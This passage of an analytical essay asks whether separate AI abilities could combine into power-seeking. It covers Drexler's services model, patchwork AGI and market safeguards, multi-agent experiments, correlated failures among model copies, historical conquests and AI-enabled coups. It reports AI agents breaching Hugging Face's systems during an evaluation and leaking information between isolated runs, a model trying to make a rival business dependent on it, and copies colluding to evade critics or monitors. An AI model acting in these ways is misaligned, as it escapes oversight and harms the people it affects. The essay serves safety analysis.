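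This is a better answer to Ngo about building the factory than about running it. Running it would involve decisions that depend on one another, like those in the simulated software company. Separate services for pricing, computing and marketing would have to pass a lot of information back and forth, and asking a person to approve every adjustment would be expensive. An integrated agent is therefore likely to have its greatest advantage in work with many small, interdependent decisions.

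### Agents that arise by accident or design

As Carlsmith also noted, coordinated specialists can act as one agent. Suppose the battery company connects its services for research, planning, borrowing and purchasing, tells them to increase profits, and lets them reinvest the proceeds. To save time, the directors start approving every recommendation automatically. The combined system now plans and acts towards one open-ended goal, although none of the services has changed.

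Drexler acknowledges that connected services could develop risky agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and he says there is no sharp boundary between agents and other systems. He considers systems that people deliberately build to maximise money an especially difficult problem. But he also argues that a group of services need not behave like a single agent, especially if its members compete, and that research could show developers which designs to avoid. The safety of the arrangement then depends on people continuing to make real choices where the arrangement calls for them.

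Someone could also build a powerful general agent on purpose. Drexler thinks this is likely "unless actively prevented", partly because services that develop AI would make it easier. He hopes such an agent would arrive in a world where advanced services already provide security and strategic advice. For that to happen, the services must come first and people must use them for defence in time. In 2023 he conceded that language models may have made general agents easier to build than he had expected.

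A person could also use the services to gain power. A director who took over every approval in the factory project would become its orchestrator, the system or person that divides a task among several agents and combines their results, and could use all the services' abilities for one goal. Dividing abilities among services makes it harder for any one service to take control, but offers little protection against whoever directs them all. Drexler includes help for malicious people among the risks of his model.

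### What language models did to the forecast

In 2019, Drexler expected developers to build broad systems by combining parts with different skills. He saw no reason to expect a compelling advantage from training one undifferentiated system on radically different tasks. For example, he thought a system that both drives well and makes witty conversation would do better with separate resources for each skill.

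Language models soon showed such an advantage for a very wide range of work. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), Matthew Barnett criticises the earlier work for neglecting foundation models, which developers train broadly and then adapt to many tasks. Barnett had understood it to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, though he allows that Drexler may not have meant this.

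Drexler had already described one of the economic forces that led to general models. If a thousand self-driving cars pool their experience, they gather it a thousand times as fast as one car, and the training cost per car is a thousandth as much. He applied this reasoning to agents with similar tasks, but with language models it came to apply to very different tasks as well.

By 2023 Drexler had adapted the proposal. He explained that an open agency consists of roles, regardless of which systems fill them, and that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". In *Role Architectures* (2023) he wrote that one general model could fill all the roles, and that similar roles might differ only in their prompts. He also accepted that language models significantly weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complex than a set of services, but he did not consider this decisive.

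Critics thought the technology had moved away from Drexler's forecast of many specialised services. A few companies had each concentrated on one large model, and the copies of a model share the same knowledge and, apart from the effects of prompts, largely the same values. If the copies ever tried to gain power, few rivalries among them would stop them, and they would behave more like one agent than a market of competing firms. Defenders of Drexler replied that the copies were not acting together. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, answered requests and did not coordinate with other copies of itself to achieve long-term goals.

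The defenders' reply is weaker in 2026. Models now run simulated businesses for a year, and in the summer AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached Hugging Face's systems. An evaluation is a limited task, so giving an agent a limited task is evidently not enough to keep it within limits. The breach shows that models can do more than answer requests, though it does not show that the copies of a model share a lasting plan.

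Drexler thinks recent developments support his view. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), he describes models that direct specialised agents, and suggests that even being a generalist is becoming a specialised role. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* adds that systems with several components now dominate, and that "agentic" products organise limited tasks instead of pursuing their own goals.

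Drexler was largely right that companies would package AI as specialised services, but wrong about how they would train it. OpenAI, for example, offers GPT-Rosalind to biologists but built it from a general model. The training matters more to the argument about power, because the services Drexler proposed in 2019 could have kept any one model from having every component ability. Assigning specialised roles to a general model cannot do that.

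### One model in several roles

The protection in the factory came partly from rules and software outside the models and partly from differences between the models. The table compares separately trained specialists with copies of one general model given different prompts.

| Protection | Separate specialists | One general model in several roles |
|---|---|---|
| Payment software enforces the buyer's spending limit | Yes | Yes |
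| The directors can read a design before anyone builds it | Yes | Yes |
| The buyer lacks the ability to hack or plan a campaign | Yes, if its training was narrow enough | No |
| The critics' mistakes are independent of the planner's | Partly, depending on their training | Much less |
| Planners and critics have conflicting aims | Yes, if developers trained them that way | Only as far as the prompts are effective |

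Limits set outside a model can restrict how far it combines its abilities, even though they are all in the same weights. For example, an instance that buys steel but has no tool for running code cannot hack a supplier.

However, a general model can do more damage if one of these limits fails. Suppose a faulty permission lets the buyer run programs on the company's computers. A system that can only buy steel could do little with this access, but a general model could look for passwords, write software and send persuasive emails to the staff, all in one episode. Separate specialists therefore give the company a second safeguard, because a system that got past its limits would still lack the abilities to exploit its new access.

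Prompts are also a weak way to give a model its aims. *Role Architectures* acknowledges that language models can readily act as deceptive or power-seeking agents, partly because their training text includes stories of AI systems that try to take over the world. Drexler proposes giving each instance a narrow role in a familiar setting and keeping the stakes of each decision low. A model then only has to behave well in that role, which is easier than behaving well on any request. Occasional mistakes are tolerable if critics can catch them and managers can revise the plan.

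Drexler also relies on short episodes, after which an instance keeps no memory. A model can still write a ten-year plan in one short episode and leave others to carry it out. For work that needs lasting memory, he recommends records that people can read and audit. He warns that companies might carelessly connect models to the internet, letting a model read pages where people have stored its earlier outputs. This would give the model an unintended memory and an unintended way to pass information to other instances.

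Using copies of one model weakens the conditions against collusion most. The copies have the same training history, which Drexler lists among the things that make collusion easier. A planner and a critic with the same weights might both treat a hidden flaw as acceptable without exchanging a message, and adding more copies of the critic may help little. Drexler accepts that copies may support one another's deception. He recommends counting several copies as a single source of information for some purposes, and using different systems for roles such as planner and critic.

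Using models from several companies would help, though it would be less convenient. The models could still make the same mistakes, because they are trained on much of the same text. Training copies of one model further for their separate roles could also make them behave differently, but a critic made this way would probably still have the planner's abilities.

Using one model in several roles therefore keeps the protection provided by permissions, budgets and human choices, but loses most of the protection that came from specialists lacking certain abilities and judging independently. Whoever controls the weights can also remove the separation between roles by giving one instance all the tools and a single goal. They would first have to build connections between the specialists Drexler described in 2019, as Meta did for Cicero, to combine them in the same way.

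## Groups of AI agents with different skills

Drexler described services that people connect on purpose, with human decisions built in. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider what could happen if companies connected AI agents for ordinary commercial reasons and nobody designed the whole. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system that can do any task people routinely do. They argue that a group of agents with complementary skills, which they call a patchwork AGI, might reach this level before any single agent does. Most safety research assumes that a single model will get there first, which would let its developer test it before release.

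Their main reason is economic. The best models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough, which creates demand for many specialised agents. Scaffolds add to the specialisation, because software that improves an agent's work in one field may make it worse in others. An agent then has a reason to pass tasks it can't do to one that can.

Part of this case is out of date. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that no model came close to having all the necessary skills, and that most could not do software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. Claude Mythos Preview has since completed AISI's 20-hour simulated network attack. As single models become more capable, a group is less likely to become general first. But the hypothesis still matters for premise 5, because a group might use every component ability towards one goal even if no member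 has them all.

### A financial report by four agents

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the idea with a report on a company's finances.

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, divides up the task and asks Agent B for data.
2. Agent B uses a search tool to find market news and the company's official filings.
3. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
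4. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends.
5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

Together the four agents can produce the report, although none could do so alone. Much depends on Agent A, the orchestrator, which has to choose the right agent for each task and give it the right instructions. Tomašev and colleagues therefore think a patchwork AGI could appear suddenly when someone adds a better orchestrator to a network, even if the other agents have not improved. It might also appear without an orchestrator if agents can find one another and buy the skills they lack. People could also take part, for example by doing physical work for agents that set the objectives.

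The agents also need a common way to communicate. Existing standards include the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI systems to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to one another. Without a standard, 20 agents that all had to work together could need 190 separate connections, one for each pair. With a shared standard, each agent needs to support only that standard. Meta's researchers had to design the link between Cicero's planner and its dialogue model themselves, and a standard removes much of that work. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if connecting agents becomes nearly effortless, networks could grow faster than the safeguards for them.

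### Noticing a patchwork and containing it

A patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival comparable to a single model's release date. The main sign would be a group that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough kinds of work to count as general. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks the best groups can do and how often new partnerships produce new abilities. They also suggest looking for an "intelligence core", a stable cluster of agents that exchange a lot of information. A sudden jump in problem-solving would be more worrying if the group were also gaining resources and coordinating more closely.

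These signs would be hard to interpret. A stable cluster of agents with heavy traffic could just be a successful supply chain. Agents can also copy, delete and restart one another, so it is unclear which ones belong to a group. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends evaluating the whole system instead of each agent, but adds that the agents and the links between them may change during use. The number of possible states also grows so quickly with the number of agents that thorough testing may be impractical.

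Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of safeguards, built around a controlled market in which agents trade services.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | To limit how agents deal with one another | Monitored gateways between parts of the market, automatic halts, deposits that an agent loses if it causes harm |
| Safety of each agent | To set a minimum standard for entry | Reliable shutdown, resistance to malicious prompts |
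| Monitoring and oversight | To detect new problems as they arise | Analysis of which agents work together, human overseers who can intervene |
| Regulation | To hold people and companies responsible | Legal liability, insurance, measures against agents that accumulate too much computing power |

The market would connect to the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure only through a few approved channels. But agents are most valuable when they can affect the outside world, and each channel that lets them do so could also let them escape. A capable group of agents might also overwhelm or manipulate the people who check its output. If a person or the group itself captured the central controls, they could switch off the safeguards. Many of the measures don't yet exist in a usable form.

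### Spread abilities and spread tasks

The four agents in the example could be different models trained for different work, with the abilities spread over the group. They could also be instances of one general model with different tools, in which case only the tasks are spread. Tomašev and colleagues allow for both, and note that copies of one model would be less likely to have conflicting aims.

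The difference matters most when an agent gains access it was not meant to have, as with the steel buyer in the battery factory. If Agent D were a copy of a general model, it could write the whole report once it had the search tool and the filings, but if it were trained only to write code, it still couldn't read the filings well.

Groups in use today are probably closer to the second kind, because most specialised products are general models with further training or different software around them. A group of copies can't have an ability that the model lacks entirely, but it can work on several things at once, make more attempts and divide a long text among its members. Experiments are needed to find out whether this makes the group more capable than one copy working alone.

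### When a group beats a single agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of group. In independent groups, the agents worked separately and a final step combined their outputs. In centralised groups, an orchestrator directed the other agents. In decentralised groups, the agents debated as equals. Hybrid groups had an orchestrator, but the other agents could also message each other directly. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, which gave 260 configurations. Every configuration had the same tools, instructions and computing budget.

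| Task | Success of a single agent | Change with the best kind of group | Change with the worst kind of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

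The changes are relative. For example, the best groups raised success in financial analysis from 35 to 63 per cent. These groups worked much like the one Tomašev and colleagues imagined. One agent studied news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third its operations, while an orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent with the same budget covered less material.

In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. A single agent made a wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A centralised group assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to do the crafting. The group used up its budget on messages about the job. Across all six sets of tasks, groups did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents on average, so the kind of task matters far more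 than the number of agents.

Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45 per cent of tasks. On the software and command-line tasks, this rule correctly predicted in 15 of 16 cases whether the best group would beat a single agent. They present the rule as a practical guide, and its statistical support weakens when they account for having only six sets of tasks.

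The rule did not hold in customer service. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, ran about 7,950 simulated conversations with airline, shop and telephone customers. In each group, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent used the database and a third advised on company policy. All three used the same model. The groups scored 28 percentage points lower than single agents on average, and 13 and 22 points lower in the two cases where the 45 per cent rule predicted a gain. Without a limit on computing, the groups at best matched single agents, while using 5.5 times as many tokens. The design handicapped the groups, because the orchestrator never saw descriptions of the database agent's tools, and the database agent made only about a quarter of the record changes exactly as ordered.

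There is a mathematical reason to expect such losses. An agent writes a message from what is in its own context, so the message can't contain more information about the right answer than the context did. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026), this becomes

I(answer; message) ≤ I(answer; context),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. An agent that sees the whole context and uses it perfectly will therefore do at least as well as one that reads only messages about it. In their experiments, a single agent matched or beat every kind of group on questions that needed several facts, except when the budget was too small for any useful reasoning.

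But real models use long contexts imperfectly, and Tran and Kiela expect groups to catch up when a single agent has too much to keep track of. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes a system that split a million-step task into single steps and completed it without an error, which no single agent comes close to doing. Kim's Minecraft tasks were also sequential, but short enough for one agent to keep track of everything it needed.

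A group may also outperform a single model only because it makes more attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, examined nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a group beat one attempt by a single model. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the single model could make several attempts and combine them, for instance by a vote. Groups scored about 4 percentage points lower on average than single models that could do this or had an equal budget.

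Giving a group of agents and a single agent equal budgets is a fair way to compare them for a company deciding which to buy. It is less relevant to danger, since a group that seeks power may have far more computing resources than one agent could use. Some tasks relevant to power can also be divided well among agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which teams of agents exploited previously unknown software flaws substantially more often than single agents did.

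### Teams of different models

Kim's groups mostly shared one model or one family of models, so they provide little evidence about abilities spread across different models. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), each team had four different models with different strengths. The four discussed a question for four rounds and then voted. Some teams were also told which member had the most expertise on each question.

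| Test | Best single model | Team not told who the expert was | Team told who the expert was | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
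| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

Teams without this help never beat their best member. Teams with it did so on four of the five tests, although each test had only 100 questions and some of the gains are small. They always scored below the last column, which shows what a team would get if it recognised a right answer whenever a member had one. In separate ranking exercises, Pappu and colleagues found that members tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's. Larger teams did worse. Compromising did make teams resistant to a member trying to sabotage them, though.

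An orchestrator can avoid such compromises by deciding which agent does what. *Team of Thoughts* (2026) reports that an orchestrator that chose among different models by skill beat both single models and groups of identical ones on reasoning and programming, but the orchestrator became less reliable as the number of models grew. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) found that teams whose members made different mistakes did better than teams chosen only for the quality of each member. But in a small test by Kim and colleagues, centralised groups of mixed models scored 12.6 points lower than groups made up only of the stronger model.

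Small communication losses can cancel out the advantage of using specialists. Suppose a plan uses three abilities once each. A general model that succeeds at each 90 per cent of the time completes the plan 73 per cent of the time. Three specialists that each succeed 95 per cent of the time would complete it 86 per cent of the time if nothing were lost in communication. But if an orchestrator has to brief each specialist and read its reply, and each of these six messages has a 3 per cent chance of losing something essential, the group's success rate falls to 71 per cent.

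The evidence supports the patchwork hypothesis mainly when the work divides into separate parts and a good orchestrator combines them. These experiments all used small teams, not a market of thousands of agents, where Tomašev and colleagues expect general capability to appear.

### Which links carry information

A developer who wants to stop a group of agents from combining their abilities can cut the links between them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives an example in which this works completely. Three agents each know one random digit, either 0 or 1, and must work out whether the sum of the digits is odd or even. Together they can find the answer, but if any one of them is cut off, the other two can only guess.

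Keeping the links doesn't guarantee success either. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gave agents different parts of the evidence for choosing among four options and let them debate. The agents chose correctly less often than they would have by guessing at random.

Cutting off communication between AI agents limits them more when they have different abilities than when they are copies of one general model assigned different tasks. A planning specialist that loses contact with the negotiating agent can't negotiate. If both agents are copies of a general model, the planner loses only what the other copy had learned, and it can negotiate for itself if it has an email account. The developer of a group of copies therefore has to restrict each agent's tools and permissions as well as its messages.

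Links between agents are also easy to overlook. In one experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, a manager worked with eight programmers who could not message one another. That left eight links to monitor, compared with 36 if every pair could talk. But all nine agents shared a folder of files, so any programmer could read what another had written there. Tomašev and colleagues propose letting agents that run code reach agents that hold data only through a monitored gateway. This helps only if the agents have no other connection.

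The agents that breached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had shared information across OpenAI test runs that were meant to be isolated. Running agents in separate episodes is therefore weak protection unless the developer also checks that the episodes stay separate.

### Who sets the goal

Using a set of abilities together requires a single goal. In the financial report, Agent A holds the goal and the others need to know only their own parts. Whoever controls Agent A could use the same group for another purpose, and the others might not notice. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jones and colleagues, which found that people can combine individually safe models to complete harmful tasks that neither model could reliably do alone.

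Dividing a task among copies of one model can also change what they do, even if nobody has a harmful purpose. In the experiment with the manager and eight programmers, Srinivasan and colleagues asked for a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because treating just 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each already costs an average of $1,445.

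Single agents based on Claude Mythos Preview mostly favoured safety. When teams of the same model wrote the program, the share of cases it caught was about 59 percentage points lower. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the program, so they were less likely to test the whole. When they did find that it missed sick patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem or treat it as someone else's. More capable models were not consistently better or worse, and on another task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between single agents and teams of any model.

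Peer review and a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable fix was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with authority to change any part of the program. This also applies to harmful goals. A group may neglect a goal that no agent is responsible for, which would make an accidental pursuit of power less effective. Having a written plan and an agent in charge would make the group better at pursuing whatever the plan contained, so overseers have good reason to watch the orchestrator and its instructions most closely.

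A shared aim can also develop without an orchestrator. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites market experiments in which AI agents divided up products or competed less without being told to. Each agent was pursuing the goal its developer had given it, so checking the agents one by one would not have revealed the problem. The paper proposes explicit rules about what each agent may do, backed by monitoring, rewards and penalties that make compliance each agent's best choice. The penalties work only if overseers can recognise collusion.

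### Whether copies fail together

The layers proposed by Tomašev and colleagues protect best if they fail for different reasons. This is unlikely if copies of one model do both the work and the checking. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) studied 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents were instances of the same model, both failed on 90 per cent of the tasks where at least one failed.

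If each agent fails on 10 per cent of tasks and the failures are independent, both will fail on 1 per cent. But in the measured overlap, both agents failed on 90 per cent of the tasks that at least one of them failed. At that rate, both would fail on about 9.5 per cent of all tasks, and a second copy would catch almost nothing that the first one missed. The overlap may partly arise because the second agent received faulty work, but using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, so sharing a model was part of the cause.

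Choosing a model from a different company brought no further improvement. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a Claude model judged a teammate in the card game Hanabi. Depending on the model, all three were wrong at once 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Mixing models removed only part of the excess, because some judgements were hard for every model.

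Drexler argues that collusion is harder when it needs many participants. This condition also protects less when the participants are copies that tend to make the same decisions. Copies may still decide differently because their instructions and contexts differ, and the sepsis experiment showed that a copy's place in a group can change its behaviour.

Similarity is also a weakness for a group of copies that tries to gain power. If one copy makes a mistake, the others are likely to make it too, and an opponent who finds a way to deceive one can probably deceive many.

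## Companies, conquests and coups

Nobody is an excellent general, banker, engineer, diplomat and propagandist at once, but groups of people have taken over countries many times, so the abilities need not all be in one mind. History can therefore help show what people with different abilities need in order to keep working together, and what tends to divide them.

### When a group counts as an agent

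In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organisations have beliefs and goals of their own. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, builds on the book and gives three conditions that any agent has to meet:

- It has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs.
- It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals.
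- It can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs.

A company can meet these conditions through its accounts and reports, the objectives its board adopts, and the work of its staff. List thinks companies really are agents, because social scientists can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents. Other philosophers call group agency a useful fiction and hold that only the members are real agents. The dispute matters little here, because a company that only acts as if it wants to control a market can still gain control of it.

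Acting together does not make a group an agent. List says that striking workers remain separate agents, even though they produce a result together. A group can be an agent even if its members disagree about its aims or fight for control of it, as long as treating the group as one agent still explains its overall behaviour.

Champagne (2012), in *Book Review*, notes that in List and Pettit's account, much depends on how the group combines its members' views into one. Majority voting can fail to do this. Suppose three directors agree that their company should attack a rival if, and only if, the rival is weak and the company has enough money.

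| | Is the rival weak? | Is there enough money? | Should the company attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict the rule they all accepted. List and Pettit proved that a voting procedure cannot always avoid such contradictions if it treats all members alike and all questions alike. To avoid them, a group needs more structure, such as voting only on the two reasons and letting the rule settle the conclusion, or letting a chief executive decide. If the company votes on the reasons, it attacks even though two of its three directors think it should not, and in that sense the company holds a view that most of its members reject.

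### How a trading company came to rule much of India

The English East India Company was a group agent that gained power on a very large scale. It received its charter in 1600 and could call on the Royal Navy from the start. According to Inkstick Media's *The Company and the State*, it gained the right to raise its own ships and soldiers in 1661. For most of the next century it was mainly a trading business.

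The decisive change came in Bengal, then India's richest province. The historian William Dalrymple tells the story in Outlook India's *Seths Underwrote The Company Raj*. Bengal's new ruler, Siraj ud-Daula, demanded 30 million rupees from the Jagat Seths, a family of bankers who handled the province's revenue. When the head of the family said this was impossible, Siraj struck him. In 1757, when the Company's commander, Robert Clive, was about to take his troops back to Madras, the bankers offered him money to help them overthrow Siraj. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, puts the payment at more than £4 million in its review of Dalrymple's book.

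Clive won the Battle of Plassey that June, largely because Mir Jafar, who commanded much of Siraj's army, had agreed to change sides. Mir Jafar then replaced Siraj as ruler. In August 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to collect Bengal's revenue. *The East India Company, British Fiscal-Militarism and Violence in India, 1765-1788* (Bérubé, 2020) describes how this burdened the Company with the economic, judicial and military duties of a territorial empire. By 1803 the Company also controlled Delhi.

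| What the takeover needed | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| Money | The Jagat Seths and other Indian bankers, and later the taxpayers of Bengal |
| Force | Mostly Indian soldiers under European officers, with ships and troops from the British state |
| Local alliances | Mir Jafar, friendly princes, merchants and landlords |
| Direction | Clive and later governors in India, answering to directors in London |

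Nobody listed in the table could have conquered Bengal alone. The bankers had no army, and Clive had too few soldiers to beat Siraj's whole army.

The direction row is the most surprising, because the Company's leaders had no plan to conquer India. *Rethinking the Origins of British India* (Roy, 2010) points out that for at least thirty years after Plassey, mainstream British politicians condemned conquest as contrary to the interests of a trading company. The Company's goal was profit, and its officers in India, months from London by ship, found that holding territory helped achieve it. Claude Fable 5 did something similar on a tiny scale when it tried to make a rival vending business dependent on it. An agent can gain power over people without anyone having set power as its goal.

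The Company met List's conditions for group agency, but the wider coalition did not. The bankers, Mir Jafar and the British Parliament had separate aims and cooperated where these overlapped. K. M. Panikkar, an Indian historian whom Roy cites, called Plassey "a transaction, not a battle". So no single person or group agent had all the abilities that won Bengal.

Historians disagree about what gave the Company its lasting advantage. Dalrymple argues that European methods of warfare gave it an early lead, but that Indian states were catching up by the mid-1760s, after which its ability to borrow and move money mattered more. By the end of the century Bengal yielded a yearly surplus of 25 million rupees, while Mahadji Scindia, a leading rival, struggled to get 1.2 million from his lands in Malwa. Between 1798 and 1806 the Company more than tripled its debt in India, and its army soon grew to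 195,000 men, about twice the size of Britain's.

Roy doubts that the bankers' support explains much by itself, because bankers prefer to lend to governments that are already sound. He gives more weight to how the Company organised its revenue. Rival states maintained their armies by granting tax concessions to commanders, which weakened the rulers with each war. The Company instead offered landlords property rights they could sell, in return for compliance. It was also lucky to hold Bengal and Awadh, where land was up to four times as productive as in the dry interior.

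Roy's account fits the argument about integration better. Several rulers in India had access to money, soldiers and allies, but the Company was unusually good at using each to gain more of the others. It used revenue to pay regular soldiers, who protected the revenue and the bankers. An AI system that coordinated the abilities of others in this way would need fewer abilities of its own.

The coordinator also kept most of the power. In 1782 the Company replaced the Jagat Seths, the bankers who had helped to put it in charge of Bengal, with another house. But its success was never assured. It needed a government bailout in 1773, and in 1780 the army of Mysore destroyed a Company division of 3,800 men at Pollilur.

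### Three conquests by small forces

The East India Company took decades, but some smaller groups moved faster. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the research project AI Impacts, examined three of them in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020).

| Conquest | The conqueror's own soldiers | What else helped |
|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Aztec empire, 1519–21 | About 500 on landing, about 1,000 at the final assault | 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors, smallpox |
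| Francisco Pizarro, Inca empire, from 1532 | 168 on arrival | A civil war, an epidemic, a captured emperor |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean ports, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 | Local allies, better ships, more support from Portugal |

Kokotajlo argues that better weapons can't fully explain these results. He doubts that 500 local warriors, who knew the country far better than the Spanish did, would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left. He guesses that experience also gave the conquerors an advantage in strategy and diplomacy. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for a century. The conquerors judged well whom to befriend, when they could break their word and which outrages people would tolerate.

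Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with a modest advantage in technology and cunning can sometimes conquer a large region, even if it knows little about the place and has serious quarrels among its own members. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him. Kokotajlo infers that an AI system might take over without revolutionary weapons or irresistible powers of persuasion. It could advise one human faction, help that faction defeat the others, and gradually become the real ruler.

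Disease is the most common objection. Macmillan's history textbook *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* says smallpox killed thousands in the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, and dramatically weakened its army. It gives the epidemic as much weight in the city's fall as military resources and strategy. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached Mexico only when Cortés was far into his campaign, that it also killed his allies, and that disease played no part in Afonso's success. These are fair points about whether disease was necessary for every such conquest, but they don't show how much it contributed in Mexico and Peru, where an epidemic could disrupt a government as well as kill its soldiers.

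At the final assault, Spaniards made up only about 1 per cent of Cortés's side, and the rest were local allies. Tlaxcala, a city-state, and other enemies of the Aztecs could reasonably have seen the war as their own, with useful foreign help, so it is misleading to say that 1,000 men defeated an empire. But the Spaniards later broke their treaties and ruled their former allies too, so a small group did end up with the power. Their success depended on an existing division, and a society without one would have been much harder to conquer.

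Kokotajlo also considers whether he picked unusual cases. He answers that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so the Spaniards' two successes were not picked from a long series of failures against similar empires. Smaller expeditions did fail. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Florida had no empire whose ruler he could capture and whose subjects he could recruit.

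These cases are stronger evidence than the East India Company that some abilities need to be combined in one agent. Cortés got most of his soldiers from allies, as an AI scientist with money might hire a hacker. But he seems to have combined strategy, persuasion and command himself, and he needed all three to recruit those allies and keep using them.

### People who can refuse, leak or defect

Dependence on others also brings rulers down. Siraj lost Bengal because his bankers and one of his commanders stopped cooperating with him. Some of Cortés's allies abandoned him during the war. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements.

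A modern coup needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to keep issuing orders, technicians to run communications and many others not to resist. Any of them may refuse, warn the government or change sides. If each person in a plot independently has a 2 per cent chance of revealing it, a plot of 10 people stays secret about 82 per cent of the time, one of 50 people about 36 per cent, and one of 200 people less than 2 per cent.

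People's choices affect one another. A soldier who dislikes a coup may still obey if he expects everyone else to, and may refuse once others refuse. Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won. Because choices are linked in this way, plotters' dependence on other people is an unreliable restraint, and many coups have succeeded despite it. But that dependence still forces would-be rulers to offer something to many people and to avoid orders that too many of them would find intolerable.

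### How AI could remove the need for helpers

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this restraint. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, discussed the work with Filan (2025) in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The three researchers are mainly concerned with people who use AI to take power, not with AI systems that take it for themselves. They think a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to take power in an established democracy, and they describe three ways this could happen.

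- **Loyal replacements:** A political or military leader replaces staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. The leader then no longer has to win over soldiers and officials.
- **Secret loyalties:** The head of an AI project builds systems that seem to serve their users but obey the builder when it matters. Military robots might pass every security test, enter service and later carry out a coup.
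- **Exclusive access:** A few officials or executives have sole use of AI that is far better than people at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading and hacking. They use it to build up power until they can stage a coup.

Exclusive access is closest to the argument about component abilities. The AI system has the abilities, and a person supplies the goal and the permissions. A system that used these abilities together would give its user a capability that once required an organisation, even if no model ever sought power on its own.

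The proposed remedies are all meant to keep several independent parties able to object. The table lists each one with the danger it addresses most directly.

| Danger | What AI developers should do | What governments should do |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal replacements | Set and enforce rules against helping with a coup | Adopt principles for official use of advanced AI |
| Secret loyalties | Have systems audited for hidden loyalties | Buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers |
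| Exclusive access | Share the most capable systems with several parties | Increase oversight of leading AI projects |

These measures are sensible, but some depend on the people they are meant to restrain. The head of an AI project may write its rules, and a president may appoint the overseers. Auditors may also miss a loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances. Sharing powerful systems makes it harder for one group to dominate the others, but it gives more people a chance to misuse those systems. Sharing them with courts, legislators and rival agencies would limit that risk better than releasing them to everyone.

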